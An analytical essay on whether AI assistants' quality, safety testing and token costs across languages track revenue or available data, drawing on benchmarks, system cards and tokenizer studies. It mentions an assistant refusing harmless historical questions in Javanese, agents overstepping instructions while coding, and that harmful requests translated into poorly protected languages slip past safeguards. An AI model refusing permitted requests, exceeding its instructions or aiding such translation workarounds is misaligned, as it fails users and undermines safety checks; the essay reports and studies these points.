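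Models handle African American Language worse than mainstream English, even though most of its speakers live in the United States, one of the world's richest markets. A company may see little revenue in improving this, because these speakers can already write to the assistant in mainstream English and few would leave over the difference. Another possible cause is the makeup of the annotator workforce. Anthropic's annotators in 2022, for example, were mostly white.

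### Harmful, irrelevant and needlessly cautious answers

Shen and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 answered harmful requests. In nine high-resource languages, at most 2% of its relevant answers were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, the rate ranged from 25% in Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. The paper's summary gives the low-resource figure as 35%, which Lucas and colleagues repeat, but the rates for the individual languages average 30%. About a quarter of all answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant, compared with almost none in the high-resource languages.

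GPT-4 is out of date, but later studies describe similar gaps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, describes a test in 12 Indian languages in which safety was consistently lower in languages with fewer resources. In *TukaBench* (2026), which tested models including Grok-4 in six African languages, people labelled 34.9% of answers as harmful, 32.7% as refusals and 32.3% as off-target. A model can therefore have a low rate of harmful answers because it misunderstood the questions rather than because it is safe. AI judges were also unreliable in these languages and agreed with the human labels least often in Amharic.

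There is much less evidence on needless refusals. Lucas and colleagues describe an assistant that refuses to tell a Javanese-speaking student about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, but would tell an English speaker. To support this, they cite Shen and colleagues, who compared languages using only harmful requests and so could not measure how often a model refuses harmless ones. Lucas and colleagues recommend that companies publish this rate for each language.

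Safety training can work well outside English. Peppin and colleagues report that teaching the Aya model when to refuse, using a stronger model's safe answers as examples, cut harmful answers by 78–89% according to human experts. This looks more like post-training than the change to initial training that Lucas and colleagues describe, because Peppin and colleagues compare the model before and after the safety step. Aya's starting model had already been trained on 101 languages, so the result is compatible with Shen's. Post-training seems to work in languages that initial training has covered and to achieve much less in others.

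### Scarce data or revenue

Shen and colleagues measured LLaMA-2 before and after post-training, which helps to separate the two explanations. The table shows what share of the relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful.

| Version of LLaMA-2-7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After Meta's own post-training | 35.6% | 57.0% |
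| After the researchers' training on balanced example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was only 3 points before post-training and 21 points after Meta's. A company concentrating its effort on its main markets could produce such a gap, but an unequal budget isn't needed to explain it. When every language got the same number of examples, the high-resource languages still gained about twice as much as the low-resource ones (20 points against 10), a slightly higher ratio than with Meta's training (42 against 23). However, bad translations may have made the "balanced" data less equal than it looked.

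Income also doesn't predict how well reward models handle a language. The next table gives Gureja and colleagues' accuracy figures for five languages. Output per person in Israel is about ten times that of Indonesia and twenty times that of India.

| Model | Hebrew | Greek | Hindi | Indonesian | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.4% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
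| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0% | 73.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 59.8% | 63.5% | 59.4% | 72.2% | 69.3% |

All four models did better in Indonesian and Vietnamese than in Hebrew and Greek, whose speakers are richer. Indonesian and Vietnamese have more text on the web than Hebrew, and both use the Latin alphabet, which may help. The last three models are open and were not built to win subscribers in Israel or Indonesia, so their results approximate what happens without commercial targeting. Scarce data also matters among languages whose speakers are poorer. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* found that models performed better in African languages with more data, although that result concerns general ability rather than alignment.

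To detect whether a company favors higher-revenue languages in post-training, researchers would need to compare how much post-training improves the assistant in each language, rather than how well the finished assistant performs. A fair test would need two languages that bring in very different revenue but have similar amounts of text, the same type of script, and similar scores before post-training. If the assistant then improved more in the higher-revenue language, and the difference grew after the company started selling to speakers of that language, scarce data would be a poor explanation.

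Outsiders can run part of this test on open-weight models, because some developers publish a model both before and after post-training. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they can measure only the finished product. They could still compare releases from before and after a targeted effort, such as Anthropic's Indian project, to see how much a language like Malayalam improved. They would also need to track a language that had a similar starting score but no new sales office, which might be Sinhala, spoken in nearby Sri Lanka. If Malayalam improved more, the comparison would show that targeted effort works and that it came with a new market, but not whether India's revenue or its population attracted Anthropic.

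## Which users release tests represent

Without a test in Malayalam, a fault in that language can't delay a launch, and engineers have no score to improve. Tests can strongly affect a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which it ran before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent.

Users under 18 have their own release tests. OpenAI built rules for teenagers into Astra's post-training and tested the result in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. Revenue from teenagers hardly explains the effort, since they probably bring in less money than adults. More likely reasons are that a bad answer could harm a child and lead to lawsuits.

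### What the system cards cover

The table compares OpenAI's card with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Tests of | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability by language | No results by language | GMMLU, an exam in 42 languages; MILU, an exam for India |
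| Particular users and conditions | Under-18s, people in mental distress, clinicians | People at risk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating; clinicians |
| Bias | No test of demographic bias | Political even-handedness, social stereotypes, elections |
| Professional work | Clinical questions, coding, workplace software | Legal work, office documents, GDPval-AA v2 |

GMMLU's languages include Hausa, Igbo and Somali but not Icelandic or Maltese, so they do not appear to have been chosen by revenue. Cohere's research lab, which also ran the Aya project, led the test's development with academic partners and volunteers, and a company that uses the test accepts their choice of languages. MILU draws on Indian exams in ten of the country's languages. India is the only country with its own language test on Anthropic's list, which fits the company's expansion there. Anthropic concedes that the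 quality of Claude's answers varies by language.

OpenAI used to publish more about languages. In 2024, it worked with outside researchers to test GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They translated two popular benchmarks into these languages and wrote a small new reading test for three of them. Revenue can't have been the main reason for choosing these five languages. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 still gave scores in more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

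The absence of such scores from the Astra card could mean that OpenAI has become less interested in these users, but there are other explanations. OpenAI drops tests once models score close to the maximum, and it may test languages without publishing the results. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported two multilingual tests of ability and a single safety figure for several languages, which can improve even if safety in one of them gets worse.

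The bias tests mostly reflect American concerns. The stereotype test on Anthropic's list, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, covers nine social categories that its designers chose for English-speaking contexts in the United States. They include race, religion and disability, but not caste. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts and criteria from its own Model Spec. OpenAI started with American English. A model could pass both tests and still favour one side of a religious dispute in Nigeria.

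OpenAI addresses speakers of smaller languages when it announces a model. The Swahili version of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores in advanced mathematics, abstract puzzles and hacking. It calls Astra the world's most intelligent and most aligned model, but the Swahili verb it uses for "aligned" ordinarily means to match or be equal. The Malayalam version uses a verb for deploying or arranging things. It isn't clear whether a person or a model translated the page. The scores on the page wouldn't reveal mistakes of this kind.

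### Test cases from users and staff

OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from difficult conversations that people have had with its products. It tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which a user reported an error. Both methods give more weight to people who use the product a lot, and the second also gives more weight to those who report errors.

A test that samples conversations at random can include very few in a rare language. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are in Hausa, and a serious fault affects one in ten of them. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten in Hausa, and about one would show the fault. Testers would probably dismiss it as an accident. A separate set of 300 Hausa conversations would contain about 30 examples of the fault, enough to establish a pattern. OpenAI looks for hard cases instead of sampling at random, which could help Hausa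 speakers if failures in Hausa stand out to the people or software choosing the cases.

Other tests represent OpenAI's own employees. The company replayed 54,218 tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding assistant, to estimate how often Astra would overstep its instructions while coding. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that outside users use Codex differently, so the result is a better guide to risk inside the company than elsewhere.

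Health is one area where OpenAI reports results for professionals separately. HealthBench tests answers to health questions in general, while HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' use. OpenAI released the cheaper model GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, even though it scored 3.8 points lower than its predecessor on HealthBench, a drop OpenAI attributes to much shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, it scored 0.3 points higher.

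A company that cared most about paying professionals might well accept that trade. But OpenAI also has a technical reason to trust the professional test more, because its scores have better predicted results on other internal tests. Scores on the general test may be close to the best that current models can reach.

Even the scoring can favour some languages. On the general test, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, to stop models from winning by writing more. If a language needed 20% more characters than English to give the same advice, a 2,000-character English answer would take 2,400 characters and lose 2.4 points, more than Astra's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Answers in a compact script, such as Chinese, would lose fewer points.

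### GDPval and the value of work

GDPval is the clearest case of a test built around economic value. OpenAI published it in September 2025 to measure how well models do paid work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP, and from each it chose occupations that have the largest total wages and are done mostly on a computer. The test covers 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which.

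Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, so a well-paid occupation can rank above one with more workers. Suppose 500,000 lawyers earn $150,000 each and 2 million carers earn $30,000 each. The lawyers' wages come to $75 billion and the carers' to $60 billion, so the lawyers rank higher although there are four times as many carers.

The choice of country matters at least as much. Farming is about 1% of American GDP, far below GDPval's threshold, but roughly a quarter of Nigeria's. GDPval has no tasks for farmers or schoolteachers, but it has some for private detectives, who rank high among computer-based occupations in retail. It also leaves out unpaid tasks, such as looking after a parent or applying for a benefit. An OpenAI study from the same month found that around 70% of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts were unrelated to work.

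GDPval is based on what workers earn, not what they pay OpenAI, so it does not quite weight users by revenue. A test of AI's effect on the economy also needs to use something like wages. A nurse in Kano may also benefit when a model gets better at an American nurse's paperwork. But developers may focus on improving their scores on the test. Anthropic's list includes GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so rival companies now compete on tasks that OpenAI selected using American wages.

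### IndQA and a very large market

OpenAI published IndQA two months after GDPval. It contains 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, on subjects such as food, law, religion and literature. The questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI had 261 Indian experts write them directly in these languages instead of translating them from English. For each question, an expert also listed what a good answer should contain. OpenAI kept only questions that its best models at the time mostly failed.

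OpenAI called India "an obvious starting point" for such tests because about a billion Indians do not use English as their main language, the country has 22 official languages, and it is ChatGPT's second-largest market. The company's reasons therefore include both need and market size.

IndQA appears to select Indian languages by number of speakers. It covers ten of the eleven with the most native speakers, leaving out only Urdu. Smaller official languages such as Assamese, Maithili and Santali are missing. Odia and Punjabi are included, so the selection is not based simply on where rich customers are likely to be.

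Expected revenue is a better explanation for why India came first than headcount or current revenue. Indonesia and Nigeria also have many people who rarely use English at home. In the same week that it published IndQA, OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of its cheap subscription, ChatGPT Go, and a company that gives away a subscription is trying to build a market. This incentive is good for Tamil and Marathi speakers, but it gives companies little reason to test languages whose speakers are both few and poor.

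### Who votes on public comparison sites

Developers also use public comparison sites as release tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site's voters in effect helped Meta choose what to launch.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) describes the site's first 240,000 votes, cast by about 90,000 people. The conversations were in more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each made up less than 2%. These shares are old, and the site has since added separate rankings for several widely spoken languages.

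Separate rankings need a lot of votes. If 0.1% of those first 240,000 votes were in Hausa, that would be 240 votes. With 50 models on the site there are 1,225 possible pairs, so most pairs would have no Hausa votes. The ranking method can estimate results for the missing pairs from other comparisons, but 240 votes would be enough only to tell very good models from very bad ones.

These votes do not follow revenue, but the voters overlap with the customers companies want, since both groups include many programmers and English speakers. Hakimov and colleagues object instead that testers using a site like this can neither control what people ask nor repeat the test.

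### Benchmarks in other languages

Many tests exist in languages other than English. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu et al., 2025) examined more than 2,000 of them from 148 countries, published between 2021 and 2024. Most used material originally written in the language being tested. But the majority came from countries with ample research resources, such as China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and English was still overrepresented even though the survey excluded English-only tests.

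Hakimov and colleagues, by contrast, describe translation from English as the dominant approach. Both accounts can be true if tests made for one language tend to use local material, while tests that cover dozens of languages tend to be translated. A company that wants one number for many languages will usually use a translated test. A low score on such a test may reflect a bad translation, and even a high score may show only that the model can answer questions about American facts in Swahili.

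Wu and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks rank models in the same order as people do, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Science and mathematics tests scored 0.70 to 0.85, while some reading comprehension tests scored only 0.11 to 0.30. Local tests agreed with local judgments more closely than translated tests did, at 0.68 against 0.47. This comparison relied mainly on Chinese, which has far more users and test material than Hausa, so the advantage of local tests could be larger or smaller in other languages.

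Half of the 16 multilingual benchmarks that Hakimov and colleagues compare with their own don't require the model to write an answer freely, so a model can score well on them by picking the right option even if it writes the language badly. Only one of the 16 involves a conversation of several turns.

A test can cover many languages and still include local material. Global PIQA, one of the two multilingual tests on Google's card, has everyday reasoning questions in more than 100 languages, written by researchers who know those languages. Many of the questions mention local foods or customs. The strongest models did well on average, but accuracy differed by up to 37 points between languages. A company that publishes only the average hides how poorly its model may serve speakers of the lowest-scoring languages, for whom such a test is most useful.

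### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading Indian and foreign AI companies voluntarily committed to sharing anonymised statistics on how people use AI. They also committed to strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations, so that AI would work across languages and cultures, especially in poorer countries. The companies could choose the languages and tests themselves.

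Public bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and France tested two open-weight models in ten languages for the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy and other risks, and had both people and AI models judge the answers. The languages included Malay, Telugu and Swahili, which is an official language in Kenya. They did not include Hausa, and Nigeria, where many people speak it, did not take part.

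There is little evidence that companies have acted on the summit commitment. Seven months after the summit, Anthropic's card listed two multilingual tests of ability, but both were older than the summit. OpenAI's card gave no results by language. Either company may have done more in private, but companies face little pressure to keep a commitment that outsiders can't check.

Peppin and colleagues proposed a standard in 2025 that would be easier to check, under which developers would list the languages each model supports and report its performance in each. Governments could then test each model in its listed languages. A company might respond by listing fewer languages, but potential customers would at least know which ones it had left out.

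### General ability and the need to choose

Developers can reasonably defend their priorities. Nobody can test every model in 7,000 languages, and a model that reasons better will probably help a Hausa speaker too. The strong agreement between science tests and human rankings supports that expectation. So does GPT-5.4's performance in Maltese, which matched its performance in English even though the Maltese market is small.

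This defence is much weaker for safety and local knowledge. Shen and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2 showed that post-training can make a model safer overall while widening the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. An English test would have shown only the improvement. Better reasoning also won't help a model identify the inheritance rules that apply to a family in Kano if it has never learned them.

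OpenAI could clearly afford tests in many more languages, though it would also need staff to run them and act on the results. Hakimov and colleagues extended their games to 30 languages by having AI models translate and check the instructions, and native speakers of six languages found little to correct. Local questions need more human work, but if each IndQA question took an expert three hours at $50 an hour, the whole test would cost about $340,000, or $28,000 per language. By comparison, one part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, which would cost $300,000 at $1.50 an hour.

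OpenAI still has to choose what to test, and the Astra card suggests that it does not choose by revenue alone. Much of the card concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade monitoring. These dangers could affect people who have never used ChatGPT, so the severity of the possible harm explains these tests better than customers' spending does.

The severity of possible harm is also a reason to test more languages. Peppin and colleagues warn that people can exploit weak safeguards in languages neglected by developers. Someone who wants help with an attack can translate the request into Hausa and translate the answer back, so testing safety in Hausa would also protect English speakers. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted more than 90% of the hostile prompts in each of its fixed test sets, but doesn't break down the results by language.

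## Whether language quality and price follow a language's economic weight

OpenAI and Anthropic publish few results by language, but anyone with access to their models can test them in different languages. If the companies' effort follows revenue, the models should work best in the languages whose speakers have the most money in total, and that total should predict quality better than the number of speakers does. Most available scores measure general ability, which depends on initial training as well as post-training, so they test the revenue-weighting claim only indirectly.

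### Research before ChatGPT

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well the technology of the time, such as translation software, served the world's population. They defined its utility in a language as

*u = performance in the language / best possible performance*

so a perfect system has a utility of 1. They then gave each language a weight, its "demand", which depends on its number of speakers, n:

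*d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)*

The exponent τ controls how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight. At τ = 1, weights are proportional to the number of speakers, and at τ = 0, all languages have the same weight. The global score is the sum of d × u over all languages.

Suppose the world had only two languages, one with 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.4, and the other with 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.9.

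| τ | Weight of the large language | Global score | Gain from adding 0.1 to the large language's utility | Gain from adding 0.1 to the small language's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 0.405 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.445 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

None of these weights depends on what speakers can pay. To test whether money mattered in practice, Blasi and colleagues counted the research papers that mentioned each language. They then assigned each language a share of national GDP based on its share of the population. The 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl, for example, are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl got 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. A language's GDP predicted its number of papers considerably better than its number of speakers did.

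About 30 million German speakers and 31 million Malayalam speakers did not speak English. Blasi and colleagues found 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 from English into German, but none between Malayalam and English.

These papers came from a research community with its own incentives. Papers that covered more languages were not cited more often, so researchers had little to gain from adding Malayalam. The counts also leave out companies' unpublished work. They show that research attention followed wealth before ChatGPT, but they don't show that the motive was to win customers.

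### Fourteen games in thirty languages

In a more direct test, Hakimov and colleagues had nine recent models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, often with each model playing alongside a copy of itself. In one game, one copy describes a word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses it. In others, the two copies bargain over a set of items, or one describes a picture for the other to redraw. A program checks whether the players followed the rules and how well they did.

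A model's score is the share of games it finished without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. GPT-5.4 finished 98.1% of its English games with an average quality of 93.6, for a score of 91.8.

Hakimov and colleagues compared the scores with each language's economic footprint:

*footprint = sum over countries of (GDP × share of the population that speaks the language)*

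The sum covers countries where the language is official. Malta's GDP is $25 billion and 88.4% of its people speak Maltese, so the footprint of Maltese is $22 billion. The table shows nine of the 30 languages, from the largest footprint to the smallest.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Footprint ($ billion) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of seven open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
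| English | 968 | 34,425 | 91.8 | 84.4 | 54.4 |
| German | 96 | 5,693 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 52.3 |
| Arabic | 321 | 2,444 | 79.1 | 69.1 | 42.2 |
| Danish | 5.6 | 399 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 50.7 |
| Irish | 1.2 | 132 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 26.3 |
| Ukrainian | 22 | 112 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 49.7 |
| Bulgarian | 5.7 | 101 | 92.4 | 80.6 | 50.7 |
| Estonian | 0.9 | 28 | 92.3 | 81.8 | 41.6 |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 22 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

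The scores of all seven open-weight models tended to rise with the footprint. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two highest were statistically significant. The scores of the two commercial models did not, with correlations of −0.13 for GPT-5.4 and −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.8. Income per speaker doesn't predict their scores well either. Ukrainian has the smallest footprint per speaker of the 30 languages, about $5,000, and GPT-5.4 scored higher in it than in English.

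A fault in the test could have hidden a real correlation. In a game about sorting objects, both commercial models scored at least 94 in 28 languages but 5 or less in Spanish and Portuguese. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few such near-zero results to the software that reads the models' answers. Spanish and Portuguese both have large footprints, so the fault lowers the correlation. Without them, the correlations are about −0.07 for GPT-5.4 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.8. There is still no clear relationship, but there are too few languages to rule out a weak one.

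The test has other limits. Each model played only once in each language, so small differences may be chance. GPT-5.4 got close to full marks in several games, so its scores had little room to differ between languages. This is less true of Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger models.

### What good Maltese says about effort

In this test, only the open-weight models followed a language's economic weight. The revenue-weighting claim predicts roughly the opposite, since companies that depend on subscriptions and business contracts should follow economic weight more closely than developers who give their models away.

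The likely reason is that open-weight models depend more on public web text. Hakimov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the amount of such text in a language and the open-weight models' performance, but almost none for the commercial models (0.03 and 0.06). Public collections contain about 35 trillion words of English and fewer than 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. GPT-5.4 scored 92 in Maltese, so it must have either learned from something else, such as text that OpenAI bought or generated, or made better use of the little public text available.

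Maltese has half a million speakers, most of whom could use ChatGPT in English, so a special effort by OpenAI to support the language would be hard to explain by revenue. If OpenAI made no such effort, good Maltese was a by-product of a better general model.

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) gives some support to the by-product explanation. GPT-5.4 did not list Balinese when the researchers asked which languages it supported, but it still translated a Balinese sentence into English. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with Akan, a language of Ghana. However, a model's description of its own abilities does not reliably show what it was trained on, and translating one simple sentence into English is much easier than giving advice in Akan.

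The 30 languages are also unusually well supported. All but six are official languages of the European Union, which supplies translated text in them. Hakimov and colleagues tested no language from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, where many large, poor language groups live. Their result shows that a small market doesn't have to mean poor quality, but not what happens to a language that lacks money, text and official backing all at once.

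### Poorer countries and their languages

Studies that include poorer countries do find a link with wealth. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested what nine models knew about events in 22 countries between 2015 and 2025. An AI model wrote the questions from news stories cited in Wikipedia's yearly summaries for each country. For events before 2023, which all nine models could have learned about, the models' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with a country's GDP and 0.15 with its population.

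The largest gap was with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for which accuracy was about 40 points lower than for the United States. The questions were in English, so poor language skills can't explain the gap. When Almeida and colleagues repeated the test in local languages, accuracy changed by less than 3% on average in 10 of 16 countries. It fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea.

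The most obvious explanation is that rich countries publish more news, in more places, that a model can learn from. Models learn facts like these mostly in initial training, so the result provides little evidence about post-training. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, and a current assistant that searches the web could look up many of the answers.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models estimated public opinion more accurately in richer countries, but GDP per person accounted for only 11–27% of the variation in their errors.

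*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models. A language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria.

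The languages with more models than their size would predict were overwhelmingly European, and included Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English, which have no customers. Occhini and colleagues attribute these three to academic prestige and to old texts that are free of copyright. They also note that in 2013 Microsoft offered translation into Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when Igbo and Somali had no machine translation, so developers' interests can evidently matter more than revenue or need.

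Their most useful result for the revenue question comes from an analysis that includes two composite measures, one of existing data and AI resources and the other of income, education and internet access. Each predicted the number of models after accounting for the other, so scarce data does not seem to be the whole reason poor groups get fewer models. But a student's experiment and a finished product each count as one model, and ChatGPT may still work well in a language that has no models of its own.

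Recent tests in South Asian languages show smaller gaps than that hierarchy suggests. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested how well models turn questions into database queries. GPT-5.6 Luna got 50.8% right in English and averaged 44.3% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap was 7 points for Sarvam 105B, which an Indian developer trained for Indian languages, and 18.6 points for Gemma 3, an older open-weight model from Google.

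In some tests the gap has closed. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) asked factual questions about India, and the newer Gemma 4 scored 66.9% in Hindi, 62.3% in Assamese and 62.2% in English. It did worst in Tamil, at 56.9%, although Tamil has several times as many speakers as Assamese and most of them live in a much richer state. In *LKValues* (2026), a set of questions about Sri Lankan society, Grok-4.3 was almost as accurate in Sinhala as in English, but Tiny-Aya-Fire, a small multilingual model, gave unusable answers to a quarter of the Sinhala questions. Speakers who can afford only a small model that runs on their own device may therefore see a much larger gap than people who use these leading models.

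The evidence for Africa is older. The models in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* did especially badly at translating into African languages. When they sorted texts by topic, Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, was among the African languages with the best results, while Yoruba's results were about as bad as Wolof's. Neither income nor number of speakers would have predicted this order. Rwanda's output is about $1,000 per person, less than that of Nigeria, where most Yoruba speakers live, and Yoruba has several times as many speakers as Kinyarwanda.

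### How tokenizers raise the price

Even when a model answers equally well in two languages, one can cost more to use, because developers who build on GPT or Claude pay per token and some languages need more tokens than others to say the same thing.

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. To build a typical vocabulary, engineers start with the smallest units of stored text and find the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample. They merge these into a new token and repeat the process until they have perhaps 200,000 tokens. Most common English words become single tokens because the sample contains so much English. A Hausa word that is rare in the sample stays split into several tokens. A single letter can take more than one token if its script hardly appears in the sample.

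Researchers usually calculate the average number of tokens per word and divide it by the English figure. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) did this for 20 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English takes 1.22 tokens per word and Hausa takes 1.64, a ratio of about 1.35. The median ratio for the 20 languages is 1.88.

| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-5's tokenizer | Gemma 4's tokenizer |
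| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.73 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer, with twice the vocabulary, lowered the ratio for Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. Google cut its Amharic ratio to a third of OpenAI's. Amharic speakers are equally poor whichever company they use, so their income can't explain the difference. Bambara, a language of Mali, is an even clearer case because its ratio with GPT-5's tokenizer is 1.98 in Latin letters but 8.92 in N'Ko, a West African script with very little text online.

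OpenAI also does better than some open-weight developers in languages with many speakers but little economic weight. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a ratio for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The paper interprets this as a sign that commercial providers have invested more in covering languages other than English.

Somide treats these ratios as differences in cost and estimates that a service answering a million messages a month with GPT-5 would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. This probably overstates the gap, because the calculation assumes that both languages need the same number of words. Amharic, like Finnish, can express in one word what takes several in English. For example, the Finnish word *talossani* means "in my house". If it takes four tokens and the English phrase takes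 three, Finnish uses four times as many tokens per word but costs only a third more.

Hakimov and colleagues paid $30.20 to run the games in Finnish on GPT-5.4, only 22% more than the $24.70 they paid for English, even though Finnish takes about twice as many tokens per word. Maltese cost 34% more than English, and Irish 118% more. Across all nine models, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. A language with both gaps would get about 69% as much performance per dollar as English.

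Unlike quality, the cost of using GPT-5.4 follows economic weight. Across the 30 languages in Hakimov and colleagues' study, languages with larger footprints tend to be cheaper, with a correlation between footprint and cost of about −0.38, or −0.54 without Spanish and Portuguese. The difference comes mainly from the text used to build the vocabulary, not from a decision to charge poorer groups more, since OpenAI charges the same price per token in every language. Wealth doesn't guarantee a low price, though. Claude Opus 4.8 uses 92% more tokens per word than the median model in German but only 11% more in Bulgarian.

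ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat monthly price, so the company bears the cost of any extra tokens. In the earlier example of falling computing costs, a user from the poorer language group brought in 80 cents a year and cost 60 cents to serve. If serving that user took 1.35 times as many tokens, the cost would rise to 81 cents, and the company would lose a cent a year on each such user. A modest difference in tokens can therefore make a poor group unprofitable while hardly affecting the margin on a customer who pays $240 a year.

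A falling local currency also raises costs for local developers, because the big providers bill in dollars. Somide calculates that the naira's fall between January 2024 and June 2026 raised the cost of the same service by 51% for a Nigerian company, even if it used only English.

Models also tend to give worse answers in languages that need more tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study of 16 African languages in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. Splitting words into many pieces may make them harder for a model to learn, but a shortage of training text could also cause both the higher token counts and the lower accuracy.

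### Income, web text and number of speakers

Languages with richer speakers usually have more web text. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The most informative languages are therefore those that rank differently on income, web text and number of speakers.

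Danish and Bulgarian have almost the same number of speakers, but Danish has four times the economic footprint. The seven open-weight models averaged 50.7 in both languages. Irish has a larger footprint than Ukrainian or Bulgarian but far less text, and the open-weight models did much worse in Irish than in the other two. Both comparisons suggest that the amount of text in a language affects these models' scores more than its speakers' income does.

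Other studies show that the amount of web text doesn't fully explain the differences. In *Skill Issue* (2026), models generally did better in languages with more web text, but two of them did nearly as well in Chinese as in English, even though Chinese has about a twentieth as much. A third model, Gemma, didn't. Developers' choices therefore matter too, perhaps including what data they add to public text. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found the lowest accuracy in Greek and Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of text and many rich speakers.

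*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested how well models apply a language's grammar to invented words, and found that the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar did. But larger communities also write more, so this may be another effect of the amount of text in a language.

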